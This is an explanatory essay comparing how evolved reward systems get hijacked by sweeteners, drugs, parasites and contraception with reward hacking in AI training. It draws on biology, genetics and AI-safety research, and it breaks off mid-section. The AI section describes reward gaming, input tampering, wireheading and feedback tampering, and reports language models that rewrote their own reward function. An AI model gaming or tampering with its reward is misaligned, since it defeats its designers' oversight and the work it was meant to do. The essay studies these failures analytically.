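# Why evolved reward systems resist some kinds of hijacking and not others, and what this suggests for AI training

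## What is a reward system, and what does it mean to hijack one?

A reward system is a set of brain circuits, or a piece of computer code, that produces a reward signal and learns from it. This signal is an internal quantity that strengthens whatever behaviour came before it. For example, a rat that finds food at the end of a left-hand passage turns left more often afterwards. Animals have reward systems because natural selection favoured them. Engineers build a simplified version into many artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which learn by trial and error to raise a computed score.

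In both cases the signal stands in for something else, which is useful work for the engineer and fitness for the animal, meaning the expected contribution of an organism or gene variant to later generations. Hijacking means obtaining the reward signal, or causing it in another animal or system, without the benefit it normally tracks. Drugs and artificial sweeteners do this to animals, and AI systems have found ways to score highly without doing the work. Animals have faced this problem for far longer than engineers have, so their defences, and the gaps in them, are worth studying.

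### From sugar to foraging

An animal choosing a meal cannot measure how the choice will affect its number of descendants, so it relies on proxies, measurable stand-ins for reproductive success, such as sweetness. Sugar carries energy, and animals that found more energy tended to leave more offspring, so gene variants that build a sugar-binding receptor on the tongue spread and persisted. When sugar binds to the receptor, nerves carry the message to the brain's reward circuits, which produce a reward signal. This signal strengthens the behaviour that led to the sugar, so the animal returns to the tree where it found sweet fruit. The animal learns this habit within its lifetime, using a receptor and wiring that evolved over many generations.

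The link between fitness and the sweet receptor is clearest where diets have changed. Wolsan and Sato (2022), in *Role of feeding specialization in taste receptor loss*, compared receptor genes across the Carnivora, the mammal order that includes cats, dogs, seals and otters. They counted 11 separate losses of the sweet receptor, affecting 27 species, all with diets or ways of eating that made the receptor of little use. The 11 species whose diets made it useful had all kept it. Li, Li and colleagues (2005), in *Pseudogenization of a Sweet-Receptor Gene Accounts for Cats' Indifference toward Sugar*, traced domestic cats' lack of interest in sweet food to a broken receptor gene. In these lineages, selection stopped removing mutations that damage the receptor, rather than acting against sweetness itself. Five species in Wolsan and Sato's sample still have a sweet receptor they seem not to need.

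Hummingbirds, by contrast, evolved a new way to taste sugar. Birds lack one of the genes for the usual sweet receptor, but according to *A Matter of Taste*, mutations in the hummingbirds' savoury receptor made it respond to sugar, and those mutations show signs of positive selection. So when what is good for an animal changes, its reward signal can evolve to match, though this takes many generations.

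Sweetness is also easy to fake. Sucralose, an artificial sweetener, activates the tongue's sweet receptors but supplies no calories. Mice have a second check in the gut. Buchanan, Rupprecht and colleagues (2022), in *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell*, found that cells in the lining of the upper intestine respond to both substances by different routes. Sugar enters the cells through a glucose transporter and makes them release glutamate onto the vagus nerve, which runs to the brain. Sucralose acts on a taste receptor and triggers the release of a different transmitter. The mice's preference for sugar over sweetener depended on the glutamate signal. *Sweet Taste Is Complex* reports that mice offered equally sweet solutions of sugar and sweetener come to prefer the sugar within 48 hours, and that silencing the nerve fibres from the gut prevents this preference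 but leaves the inborn attraction to sweetness intact.

The gut's check is better than the tongue's, but it is still a proxy. Buchanan and colleagues also infused a sugar analogue that passes through the glucose transporter but that the cell cannot metabolise, and the vagus nerve responded to that as well.

### Prediction errors, wanting and liking

Much of the learning in this chain runs through dopamine, a chemical messenger that a small group of midbrain neurons releases. In the standard account, a burst of dopamine does not report reward as such. It reports a reward prediction error:

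prediction error = reward received − reward expected

Suppose a monkey finds a fig tree whose fruit is worth 10 units of reward.

1. On the first visit the monkey expects nothing and receives 10. The error is 10 − 0 = +10. Dopamine neurons fire a burst, and the monkey's expectation for that tree rises.
2. After many visits the monkey expects 10 and receives 10. The error is 0, the neurons do not respond to the fruit, and the expectation stays where it is.
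3. One day rivals have stripped the tree. The monkey expects 10 and receives 0. The error is −10, the neurons fall below their resting rate, and the expectation drops.

Between the first step and the second, the expectation closes a fraction of the remaining gap on each visit. If the fraction is half, the expectation rises from 0 to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75.

Recordings from awake monkeys fit this pattern well. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* (Schultz, 2010) reports that 75 to 80 per cent of midbrain dopamine neurons fire briefly after an unpredicted food or drink. As the monkey learns that a light or a sound comes first, the neurons' response to the drink fades and they respond to the cue instead. *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* points out that machine learning uses the same definition of prediction error, which is one reason why comparisons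 between brains and AI training rest on more than shared vocabulary.

Schultz infers that if dopamine bursts are what reinforces behaviour, a constant reward soon stops reinforcing it, and only an increasing reward continues to. This limit applies to food, but it might not apply to a chemical that raises dopamine directly. On the simplest reading of the prediction-error formula, such a chemical would register as "better than expected" however often the animal had taken it.

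Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) seriously challenge the standard account in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*. They trained thirsty mice to associate a tone with sugar water, waiting 60 seconds between trials for one group and 600 for the other. The first group needed about 94 pairings to learn and the second about 9, so both took roughly the same total time. Standard prediction-error models don't predict this pattern, since they treat the speed of learning as a free parameter. Burke and colleagues favour a model in which a reward triggers a backward search for whatever preceded it. Others have published evidence for the standard, forward-looking view, and the question remains unsettled. The dispute matters little for hijacking, because in both models dopamine helps determine what the animal learns from a reward.

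Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, distinguish "wanting", the motivational pull of a reward or its cues, from "liking", the pleasure of getting it. Rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in key reward regions never ate or drank voluntarily, but they still licked their lips normally when an experimenter put a sweet solution in their mouths. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who also have too little dopamine, give normal ratings for the taste of sugar and milkshakes. People can also want a reward without liking it. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for salt water or another for a dose of cocaine too small to feel. They said both buttons were worthless, but pressed the cocaine button more.

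*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* is more sceptical, arguing that wanting normally follows the value of the reward and that the two diverge mainly when something artificial disturbs the dopamine system. That may well be right about everyday life, but drugs are an artificial disturbance of this kind. A hijack can therefore keep control of an animal's behaviour without giving the animal much enjoyment.

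### Where a hijack acts, and where it comes from

Some hijacks feed a false input to reward circuits that are working normally. This happens when a person tastes sucralose, or when a nesting bird sits on one of the oversized dummy eggs that the biologist Niko Tinbergen made. Biologists call an exaggerated fake a supernormal stimulus if it draws a stronger response than the natural object.

Other hijacks bypass the senses and act on the reward signal itself. In the classic case, James Olds and Peter Milner's rats pressed a lever to switch on an electrode in their brains. Drugs act on the signal chemically. Tan, Browne and colleagues (2024), in *Drugs of abuse hijack a mesolimbic pathway that processes homeostatic need*, watched individual neurons in the nucleus accumbens, a reward region of the brain, while mice ate, drank and received cocaine or morphine. Among 111 neurons of one major type,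 only five responded to cocaine alone. Most of the cells that cocaine activated also responded to food or water, and those that responded to all three responded most strongly to the drug. Mice on either drug ate and drank less and lost weight. When the researchers silenced neurons in the region, the drugs no longer had that effect. So cocaine acts through the same reward pathway as hunger and thirst, but more strongly.

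Some cases of hijacking differ from the others in that another organism benefits. A cuckoo that lays in a warbler's nest gains a chick that the warbler does the work of raising, and some parasites change a host's behaviour in ways that help the parasite spread. The mechanisms can be the same as in the other cases. The cuckoo's egg is a false input, much like Tinbergen's dummy, and a parasite may act on its host's brain chemistry as a drug does.

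That gain matters over generations. A fake that comes from a new environment does not change when its victims get better at resisting it. If ignoring sucralose helped mice reproduce, that trait could spread, while sucralose would stay the same. An evolving adversary does change. Once warblers reject eggs that poorly match their own, cuckoos that lay better matches leave more young. Some cases combine both. The coca plant evolved cocaine, but the refined powder is recent, and a food company that adjusts its recipes according to sales is running its own selection process.

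### Reward hacking, tampering and wireheading in AI

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI closest to evolved reward systems. An agent chooses actions using a policy, a rule that is usually a neural network. A reward function, which may be a few lines of code or another trained network, scores the results, and training shifts the policy towards whatever scored well. Reward hacking is when the system scores highly in a way its designers did not intend. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess. The robot could earn this reward by cleaning the office or by switching off its own camera.

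*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines the idea formally. It compares a true reward, which measures what the designers want, with a proxy, which the agent is trained on. The pair is hackable if some change of policy raises the expected proxy score and lowers the expected true score. In the paper's example, a house has an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward gives 1 point for each clean room. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, no change of policy raises the proxy score and lowers the true one. If the proxy counts only the attic, switching from cleaning the other two rooms to cleaning the attic alone raises the proxy score from 0 to 1 and lowers the true score from 2 to 1.

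Safe proxies are very rare. If the agent may choose among all possible policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks no policy above another. Suppose both rewards have the same best policy and the same worst policy. The agent can toss a weighted coin at the start to choose between them, and adjusting the weight gives a mixture at every level in between. Any other policy therefore ties with some mixture on the true reward and with some mixture on the proxy. If those mixtures differ, one halfway between them scores higher than the policy on one reward and lower on the other, which makes the pair hackable. To avoid this, each policy must tie with the same mixture on both rewards, which means that both rank all policies the same way.

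Applied to biology, the result makes it unsurprising that sweetness can be exploited, because almost any proxy can be. But it is little help in predicting how often this will happen. Skalse and colleagues stress that their definition is strict, and that a hackable proxy may never lead to hacking if training never reaches the bad policy. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) offers a less demanding definition. Under this definition, a proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward under some ordinary base policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. This is closer to the biological case. Sweetness tracked nutrition well enough under ancestral foraging, and the trouble starts when an animal can pursue sweetness much harder than its ancestors could.

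Reward tampering is reward hacking that changes the reward process itself or its inputs. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) illustrates two types with a small grid world, where the designers want the agent to push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. In one version, the agent can tamper with the reward function because some of the floor tiles hold the reward settings. The highest-scoring agent steps on a tile so that rocks earn points too, then collects everything. In another version, the agent can tamper with the function's input by doing the equivalent of taping pictures of diamonds over its own camera lens, and it scores best by filling its view with them.

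When a reward function learns from human feedback, an agent may also tamper with the function by influencing that feedback, which Everitt and colleagues call feedback tampering. Gaming, by contrast, exploits what the function already rewards, without altering the reward process or its inputs. In one boat-racing game, for example, the agent circled to collect bonus items and never followed the course.

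Wireheading means stimulating or altering one's own reward system directly instead of earning the reward. The word comes from the electrode experiments. Here it covers only direct interference with the reward function or its output, though some authors use it for every kind of tampering.

| AI term | Nearest biological case | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming | Preferring a sweetener or an oversized egg | The agent finds the loophole by its own search; someone else usually supplies the animal's fake |
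| Input tampering | Wearing a virtual-reality headset for excitement | An animal needs the same senses to stay alive; an AI's reward function may have separate sensors |
| Wireheading | A rat with an electrode, or a drug user | Current and drugs raise the signal; an agent with access to the code can also rewrite what earns it |
| Feedback tampering | A cuckoo chick begging from its foster parents | The AI stands in the cuckoo's place, and the human in the warbler's |

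Tampering has now been observed in experiments. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews work in which language models trained on a series of increasingly gameable tasks later rewrote their own reward function, without being trained to do so. This happened in fewer than one per cent of cases, and only after a training sequence that the experimenters had arranged for the purpose. The result shows that tampering of this kind is possible, but it is weak evidence of how common it would be in ordinary training.

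Two more differences between animals and AI affect every row of the table. First, the "true reward" in AI is what the designers intended, and a policy that violates it survives unless somebody notices. Natural selection works without an observer, since animals that starve beside a lever leave no offspring. Second, an animal's reward system operates throughout its life, whereas a language model usually stops receiving reward once training ends. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore separates reward hacking, which happens during training, from specification gaming in deployment, where a finished model exploits flaws in its task. Specification gaming often grows out of reward hacking, but a model that cheats in deployment is acting on habit, without any reward to sustain it.

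## Why does natural selection leave some weaknesses open and close others?

Animals find food and sex rewarding in themselves, which leaves them open to hijacking. A reward system that responded only to offspring would be the obvious way to prevent this. An animal with such a system would eat fruit only because it understood that energy helps it raise young, so sucralose would not appeal to it. The reasons animals did not evolve this way also help predict which hijacks selection can correct later.

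### Why food and sex are rewarding in themselves

An animal has too few offspring to learn from them which choices are best. Suppose a bird raises an average of 2.2 chicks a year if it feeds in one valley and 2.0 if it feeds in another. A bird that breeds for four years can't detect the difference, because luck will change its total by more than that. But it eats thousands of meals, so it can soon tell which valley gives more food per hour. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, argues for this reason that an animal judging its choices by offspring alone would make mistakes it could avoid by judging them by food.

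The formal version uses a two-armed bandit, a choice between two slot machines with unknown odds. Each pull yields some amount of food, and each amount of food leads to a certain expected rate of offspring. Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, shows that an animal that inherits the right conversion from food to offspring, and uses it as its reward, needs only a simple rule of thumb to adapt to whatever odds it meets. Conversely, any rule that does as well as possible for all odds must behave as if it contained this conversion. The animal in effect benefits from the experience of many ancestors. In a 1978 experiment that Robson cites, great tits facing a problem of this kind came within 5 per cent of the maximum payoff.

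Reward values are also compact. An animal that chooses between two of 100 foods at a time would need 4,950 separate instructions to cover every pair, but only 100 reward values.

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, add a reason that has to do with knowledge. They prove that if animals understood perfectly how the world works, rewarding offspring alone would be best. Their model shows what changes when the understanding is imperfect. An animal can take an option, such as eating, or decline it. Taking it leads to successful reproduction with probability *p*, and declining it with probability *q*. The animal does not know *p* or *q*. It gets a noisy cue about each and turns both cues into estimates by the same rule, since (the authors assume) mutation cannot fit a separate rule to every situation. Success brings a reward of 1, and the act of eating brings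 a reward of its own, *y*. The animal therefore eats when

*y* + estimated *p* − estimated *q* > 0

Selection then adjusts *y*. The best value is zero only if the two options are equally good on average whenever they look equally good to the animal. Otherwise, the best *y* cancels the animal's error in these borderline cases.

In one of their examples, *p* can be anything from 0 to 1 and the animal sees it exactly, while *q* is always 1/3 but the cue for it is pure noise. When the options look equal, *p* averages 1/2, so eating is the better choice by 1/6. The best reward for eating is 1/3. Working through the example gives a success rate of 50 per cent for an animal with no such reward, 52.5 per cent for one with the best reward, and 55.6 per cent for one with perfect knowledge. The best reward therefore makes up a little under half of the difference between having no reward and having perfect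 knowledge.

The strength of a reward therefore reflects how badly the animal would otherwise misjudge an act, not how valuable the act is. An animal that enjoys sex and knows that courtship leads to it needs no separate reward for courtship. Where an animal's own information is nearly worthless, the best reward is so large that the animal's judgement hardly affects what it does. Samuelson and Swinkels give the examples of blinking and of coughing after swallowing water the wrong way. If they are right, a hijack that triggers such an urge will be hard to resist even for an animal that knows the act is a mistake.

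Their model also explains why a temptation within reach is harder to refuse than a distant one. A person may have good information about whether hunting is dangerous today but poor information about whether skipping a meal is safe, because famine can return after many good years. A reward system that makes it unpleasant to leave a steak uneaten only when the steak is present gives judgement more weight in deciding whether to hunt than in deciding whether to eat. Bakeries benefit from this when they let the smell of fresh cookies drift through a shopping mall.

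Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection doesn't build in better knowledge instead because mutations can't easily produce it. A mutation can easily make a sexual urge stronger or weaker, but is unlikely to produce an animal that knows that a random sexual encounter has about a 2 per cent chance of leading to a birth, and how that figure varies with a partner's age and health. Likewise, a gene variant that makes people like carrots slightly more can spread if carrots do them good, even if the chain from vitamin A to healthy children is long and nobody understands it.

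These models show only that proxies would be advantageous under certain assumptions. Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson's scenarios ignore several relevant ideas from other evolutionary theorists. Selection also may not find the best reward. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, also trace rewards back to evolution, but they follow the economist Herbert Simon in holding that organisms adapt well enough to get by, which is well short of optimising. The point about mutation doesn't depend on optimality, though. Selection can change the strength of an existing reward in small steps, but it has much more trouble producing an animal that recognises a new kind of fake.

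### When a defence pays for itself

Suppose that a hijack exists and that a gene variant arises which partly protects against it. Whether the variant spreads depends on four quantities:

- Exposure is the chance that an animal meets the hijack during its life.
- Harm is the fraction of its expected offspring that an exposed animal loses.
- The share prevented is the part of this harm that the defence removes.
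- Cost is the fraction of expected offspring that the defence itself takes away, and carriers pay it whether or not they ever meet the hijack.

If an animal with neither the hijack nor the defence has a fitness of 1, then the averages are

fitness without the defence = 1 − exposure × harm

fitness with the defence = 1 − exposure × harm × (1 − share prevented) − cost

Subtracting the first from the second gives the condition for the defence to spread:

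exposure × harm × share prevented > cost

Suppose a hijack reduces its victims' offspring by 30 per cent, and a defence prevents half of this loss but lowers the fitness of every animal that carries it by 0.005. If 2 per cent of animals meet the hijack, the defence prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.003. This is less than 0.005, so selection removes the defence. If 5 per cent meet the hijack, the defence prevents an average loss of 0.0075 and spreads with a net advantage of 0.0025. The gain and loss are equal when about 3.3 per cent of animals meet the hijack.

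A defence with an advantage of 0.0025 spreads slowly. In a simple haploid model, in which each individual has one copy of every gene, the odds of carrying the defence are multiplied by 1.0025 each generation. For the defence to spread from 1 per cent of the population to 50 per cent, the odds must rise 99-fold, which takes ln 99 ÷ ln 1.0025, or about 1,840 generations. The table varies only the exposure, with the harm, the share prevented and the defence's fitness penalty held fixed. The last column assumes 29 years per human generation.

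| Exposure | Saving | Advantage after cost | Generations from 1% to 50% | Human years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.003 | −0.002 | The defence disappears | – |
| 5% | 0.0075 | 0.0025 | 1,840 | 53,000 |
| 20% | 0.03 | 0.025 | 186 | 5,400 |
| 100% | 0.15 | 0.145 | 34 | 1,000 |

Severity alone does not guarantee a defence. If a hijack sterilises every victim but reaches only one animal in a hundred, this particular defence prevents exactly as much loss as it causes. The loss it causes matters as much as exposure and is easy to overlook. An animal that grows warier of sweetness will pass up some real fruit every day, even when nothing is trying to fool it.

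### How strong selection has been in practice

Ancient DNA now lets us measure directly how strongly selection has acted on people. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (2026), Akbari, Perry and colleagues analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient individuals from Europe and the Near East, spanning 18,000 years, and from 6,438 living people. For each gene variant, they tested whether knowing when a person lived helped predict how common the variant was, after accounting for how closely everyone in the sample was related. They found a consistent trend, with more than 99 per cent probability, at 479 places in the genome.

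The median selection coefficient at these places was 0.86 per cent. On the scale Akbari and colleagues use, this corresponds to an advantage of about 0.0043 per generation in the haploid model. The worked example's advantage of 0.0025 would be near the smallest they could detect. So the example is plausible, but even a study of this size would miss many defences that are as weak or weaker.

Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, report only 31 signals of selection across five regions of the world: 24 in Europe, four in East Asia, three in the Americas and none in Africa or South Asia. They attribute most of the difference between studies' European counts to where each study set its threshold for significance. They also estimate that their test would detect only about half of the European variants with a selection coefficient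 of 2 per cent, and fewer elsewhere. The lack of signals in Africa and South Asia is therefore weak evidence that selection was absent there.

The variants that Akbari and colleagues list as shaped by selection were three to eight times as likely as similar variants picked at random to affect blood, immunity and inflammation, but no more likely to affect mental and nervous traits. Infection easily meets the condition for a defence, since nearly everyone is exposed to pathogens and many victims used to die before having children. Selection has also acted on the brain, but its effect is spread over many variants. The researchers had to drop 825 places in the genome from the analysis before the trend in variants linked to schizophrenia disappeared. A defence that depends on changing the brain's reward circuits may also have to evolve through many variants.

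The pressures also changed direction, so a defence that needs 1,840 generations of steady conditions will seldom get them. One version of an immune gene called *TYK2* rose from almost nothing to about 9 per cent of the population between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell back to about 3 per cent. More than 80 per cent of people with two copies develop clinically significant tuberculosis. Akbari and colleagues suggest that the mix of local diseases changed, making a once beneficial version harmful. Colbran and colleagues find that selection for digesting milk in adulthood was strong in Europe until about 100 generations ago and then weakened, whereas selection on an alcohol-metabolising gene in East Asia grew stronger.

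### What can still stop a useful defence

A defence may satisfy the inequality and still fail to spread. Every new mutation begins as a single copy, and its first carrier may die young for unrelated reasons. By a standard approximation, the chance that a new variant avoids this early loss is about twice its advantage. For an advantage of 0.0025, the chance is one in 200. In a population of a few hundred breeding animals, random drift (the chance rise and fall of variants) would outweigh an advantage of this size even after the variant had become common. Akbari and colleagues estimate that steady selection in one direction explains only about 2 per cent of the changes in variant frequency in their data.

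Selection also depends on which mutations occur. The sweet receptor was lost 11 times in the Carnivora, which was possible because many different mutations can break a gene. Telling sugar from sucralose is harder, and mice do it with a separate sensor in the gut. When a defence requires new machinery like this, a population may wait a very long time for the first useful mutation, however strong the selection pressure.

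Some defences would impair the other functions of the circuit they protect. Cocaine, for instance, acts mostly on neurons that also respond to food or water. A mutation that made these neurons less responsive might protect a mouse from cocaine, but would probably also make it slower to eat and drink. In terms of the inequality, a shared circuit increases the harm done by the defence, which every carrier suffers daily.

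According to the standard theory of ageing, selection is also weak against harm that arrives after an animal has finished reproducing. The best-known human example is the ε4 version of the *APOE* gene, which raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. In *Variants near CHRNA3/5 and APOE have age- and sex-related effects* (2016), Joshi, Fischer and colleagues conclude that this variant has probably escaped selection because it shortens life long after the childbearing years.

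*Identifying genetic variants that affect viability in large cohorts* (Mostafavi, Berisa and colleagues, 2017) draws nearly the opposite lesson from similar data. The researchers searched the whole genome for common variants that affect survival and found almost none with an effect as strong as that of ε4, although their method had about a 93 per cent chance of detecting one. Such variants must arise often, unless very few places in the genome can mutate in this way. Since they are not common today, something must keep them rare, and the researchers think it is selection. Selection could act on harm late in life because older men can still father children, and older people of both sexes can help relatives raise theirs. The researchers suspect that ε4 is common only because some recent change in the environment made it more harmful than it used to be.

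Their argument is indirect, since it rests on variants they did not find. But it is a good reason not to assume that harm late in life escapes natural selection. Selection acts less strongly against late harm than against early harm, and how much less depends on what older animals do for their kin.

### Tobacco

Nicotine offers a test of this, because a common gene variant affects how much people smoke. The variant lies in a cluster of genes, *CHRNA5*, *CHRNA3* and *CHRNB4*, that encode parts of the receptor to which nicotine binds. According to *Proxy gene-by-environment Mendelian randomization study*, the variant probably acts by changing a single amino acid, which makes the receptor respond less to nicotine. Smokers who carry the variant smoke about one more cigarette a day for each copy. *The CHRNA5–A3–B4 Gene Cluster and Smoking* notes that animal experiments had pointed to other parts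 of the receptor, so hardly anyone had expected this gene to matter. In the sample of mothers studied in *The Interplay between Maternal Smoking and Genes in Offspring Birth Weight*, 44 per cent had one copy of the variant and 11 per cent had two.

Mostafavi and colleagues reasoned that a genetic variant with no effect on survival should be equally common at every age. They tested this in 57,696 Americans of European ancestry and in the parents of people in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. The parents had not given DNA, so the researchers used their children's, which carries half the information. They grouped 88,595 fathers and 71,783 mothers by age at death in five-year steps, and adjusted for differences in ancestry and laboratory processing.

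For fathers, only the region of the genome containing *CHRNA3* passed the usual threshold for significance. The risky version became rarer the longer fathers had lived, and its frequency fell almost linearly across nearly all ages. The result passed the threshold in a test for a steady trend with age (*P* ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰) but fell slightly short in a test that allowed any pattern (*P* ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁷). The American sample showed a similar but weaker trend. About a third of the British participants had entered the study partly because of their smoking habits or lung function, which could have distorted the result, but the trend was much the same in the rest.

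Joshi and colleagues, who had used many of the same families, estimated the loss at 0.86 years of life per copy for fathers and 0.60 for mothers. Each copy raised fathers' death rate by about 10 per cent between the ages of 40 and 75, and by only 3 per cent after that. Men of that generation smoked more than women, which probably explains why the effect on fathers is easier to see. *A Prospective Analysis of Genetic Variants Associated with Human Lifespan*, with more than 658,000 samples, later found the effect in mothers as well. How much carriers smoke may not explain the whole effect, because the variant still predicts lung cancer after researchers adjust for how much people say they smoke. Carriers may be more vulnerable to smoke, or people may only be reporting their smoking inaccurately.

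In terms of the inequality, exposure to tobacco was very high in the twentieth century and the protective version of the gene was already widespread, but smoking did little harm to reproduction. Joshi and colleagues counted only deaths after 40, when most parents have had their children, so a lost year of life means far less than a year's worth of lost reproduction. Smoking in pregnancy can harm the next generation more directly, which is one reason researchers use the same variant to study birth weight.

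Selection has also had little time to act, because cigarettes have been a mass product for only about five generations. Even if the risky version reduced its carriers' reproduction by 1 per cent per copy, which is a generous assumption, five generations of selection would lower its frequency only from 33 per cent to about 32. Joshi and colleagues say that the harm has been "hidden from natural selection" because nicotine dependence is a modern risk, and this seems a better explanation here than late harm alone.

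Trends in ancient DNA don't always show which trait selection acted on. Over the past 10,000 years, selection in West Eurasia has made gene variants associated with smoking today less common, lowering a combined score for them by about 0.68 standard deviations. Tobacco arrived there only about 500 years ago, so selection must have acted on something else these variants do, and any protection against smoking was a by-product. A circuit's other functions can therefore give it a defence by accident, as well as prevent it from evolving one.

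### Contraception

Contraception lets people get the reward of sex without the offspring that led selection to favour that reward. "Harm" here means only having fewer descendants. It is not a judgement about whether small families are good for the people in them. By this definition, contraception looks like a hijack that selection should correct, because exposure is close to universal in many countries and the effect falls within the reproductive years. *The Biodemography of Fertility* adds that because few children now die young, the important question for human evolution has become whether people have children and how many.

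Samuelson and Swinkels' reasoning suggests how selection would correct this weakness. While sex reliably led to births, people needed little separate desire to have children, just as an animal that enjoys sex needs no separate reward for courtship. Contraception breaks the link between sex and births, so a variant that strengthened the desire for children, or made people worse at using contraception, should now do better than before.

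Contraception is not the only cause of smaller families. *The Global Decline in Human Fertility* cites Albania, which banned contraception until 1992. Births per woman there fell from 6.5 in 1960 to 2.0 in 2002, ten years after the ban ended. In Singapore, South Korea and Hong Kong, they fell from more than five to two or fewer in about 20 years. This is far too fast for genetic change to have caused the decline or done much to resist it, so any substantial genetic resistance would have to come in later generations.

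Whether natural selection closes a weakness depends on heritability, the proportion of the variation among people that comes from differences in their genes. In 1930 the geneticist Ronald Fisher reported that a woman could expect 0.21 extra children for each extra child her mother had, and 0.11 for each extra child her grandmother had. He put the heritability of fertility at 0.4. Collins and Page (2018) review later work in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* and settle on a range of 0.2 to 0.4. Among Danish twins, the heritability of fertility was near zero before families began to shrink, and reached 0.4 to 0.5 in women as family size fell. This is probably because once people can choose how many children to have, inherited differences in what they want affect how many they have.

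*Parents face quantity–quality trade-offs between reproduction and investment in offspring in Iceland* also found, across decades, that fertility was more heritable when families were smaller. However, its estimates simply double the correlation between relatives, so they include the effects of upbringing. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* favors a much lower heritability of 0.15, from a study of birth intervals that carefully controlled for outside influences.

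Collins and Page put heritability into the United Nations' population model. The UN assumes that once fertility has fallen, it hovers around a long-term average. They replace this assumption with the breeder's equation, which farmers and geneticists use to predict how a trait responds to selection:

change per generation = heritability × (average family size among children − average family size among adults)

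The two averages differ because large families contain more of the children. If three women have 0, 1 and 5 children, the average is 2 per woman. But five of the six children belong to a family of five, so the average child's family has 4.3 children. Collins and Page assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern that independent random events produce. The gap between the averages is then exactly 1 at any level of fertility. With a heritability of 0.3, fertility rises by 0.3 children per woman in each generation. A country at 1.8 would be back at 2.1, roughly the level that keeps a population stable, after about 30 years.

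The model projects a world average of 2.21 births per woman by 2100, compared with 1.82 in the standard version. The figures for Europe are 2.46 and 1.83. The model's projected world population in 2100 is 12.4 billion instead of 11.3 billion, and it is still growing.

The size of this rebound depends heavily on the inputs. With a heritability of 0.15, fertility would rise half as fast. The Poisson assumption matters too, because in general the gap equals the variance in family size divided by the mean. If nearly everyone has one or two children, the gap shrinks and so does the rebound. The Institute for Family Studies article *Will evolution undo the demographic transition?* says it is unfortunate that Collins and Page did not use real distributions, but adds that earlier research found that the Poisson pattern fits well.

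*Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* argues that widespread birth control has reduced the opportunity for selection, whereas *Is there still evolution in the human population?* argues that small differences in family size now have large effects on fitness. Both can be true because fewer people have very large families, but one extra child is a gain of 50 per cent over an average of two and only 17 per cent over an average of six.

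Some direct evidence suggests a rebound. Collins and Page cite a study of Danes born in 1968 and 1969, in which the 8.8 per cent who had four or more siblings produced 15.1 per cent of the group's births by the end of 1994. The group was about 26 years old by then, so part of the difference may be due to people from large families having children earlier. They also cite work on an industrialised population in which the same genetic influences affected the numbers of children and grandchildren people had. This suggests that people with many children do not lose the advantage a generation later.

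Burger and DeLong (2016) argue in *What if fertility decline isn't permanent?* that demographers have treated the decline as irreversible without good reason, since fertility is partly genetic and responds to conditions. Many demographers still doubt that the decline will reverse because, as *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* reports, past baby booms were short and none reversed the long-term trend. The same article suggests that selection may already be shaping people to value reproduction over the pursuit of status, but it calls for psychological research on this and cites none that shows it.

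A rebound would also require selection to keep acting in the same direction, which the ancient DNA gives little reason to expect. Over most of the past 10,000 years, selection in West Eurasia favoured variants now associated with more years of schooling, but in Iceland during the last century it acted against them. Collins and Page acknowledge that heritability differs between populations, that it may involve different genes in different countries, and that their model leaves out any new cultural change that might lower fertility again.

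The last of these objections is the most serious. Collins and Page discuss a model by Martin Kolk, Daniel Cownden and Magnus Enquist in which children inherit a preference for large or small families from their parents but copy their way of life from other people. When a single new low-fertility lifestyle appears, birth rates drop and then recover, as people who want many children despite the new lifestyle come to make up more of the population. When new lifestyles keep arriving, birth rates can stay low indefinitely, because a preference that resists one lifestyle may give no protection against the next. Even if fertility does recover, the delay has large consequences. *Long-term population projections* finds that the size at which world population settles is very sensitive to the year in which fertility starts to rise. Selection would have to begin again on a different trait if a new development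 depressed fertility, and Collins and Page mention one possibility, virtual reality attractive enough to change how people spend time together.

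## Why do animals prefer exaggerated fakes, and when do they come to reject them?

A virtual world that people preferred to real company would be a supernormal stimulus, an exaggerated fake that an animal prefers to the real thing. Biologists have been making such fakes for birds for more than 70 years. Their experiments suggest that animals fall for exaggeration because evolution and learning have tested their responses only on things that they or their ancestors met. Whether a population comes to reject a fake depends mostly on how common and harmful the fake is, and on how often a more suspicious animal would reject the real thing by mistake.

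### Gull eggs and gull bills

Tinbergen described an oystercatcher, a shorebird, trying to brood a dummy egg far too large for it instead of its own. His pupil Gerard Baerends studied such preferences in herring gulls. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, Baerends painted about 200 fake eggs with different patterns, made others that were giant, square or glass, and took them to a gull colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling. A gull that finds an egg just outside its nest rolls it back in with its bill. Baerends could therefore rank the dummies by the gull's preference, by placing two on the rim and noting which one it retrieved first.

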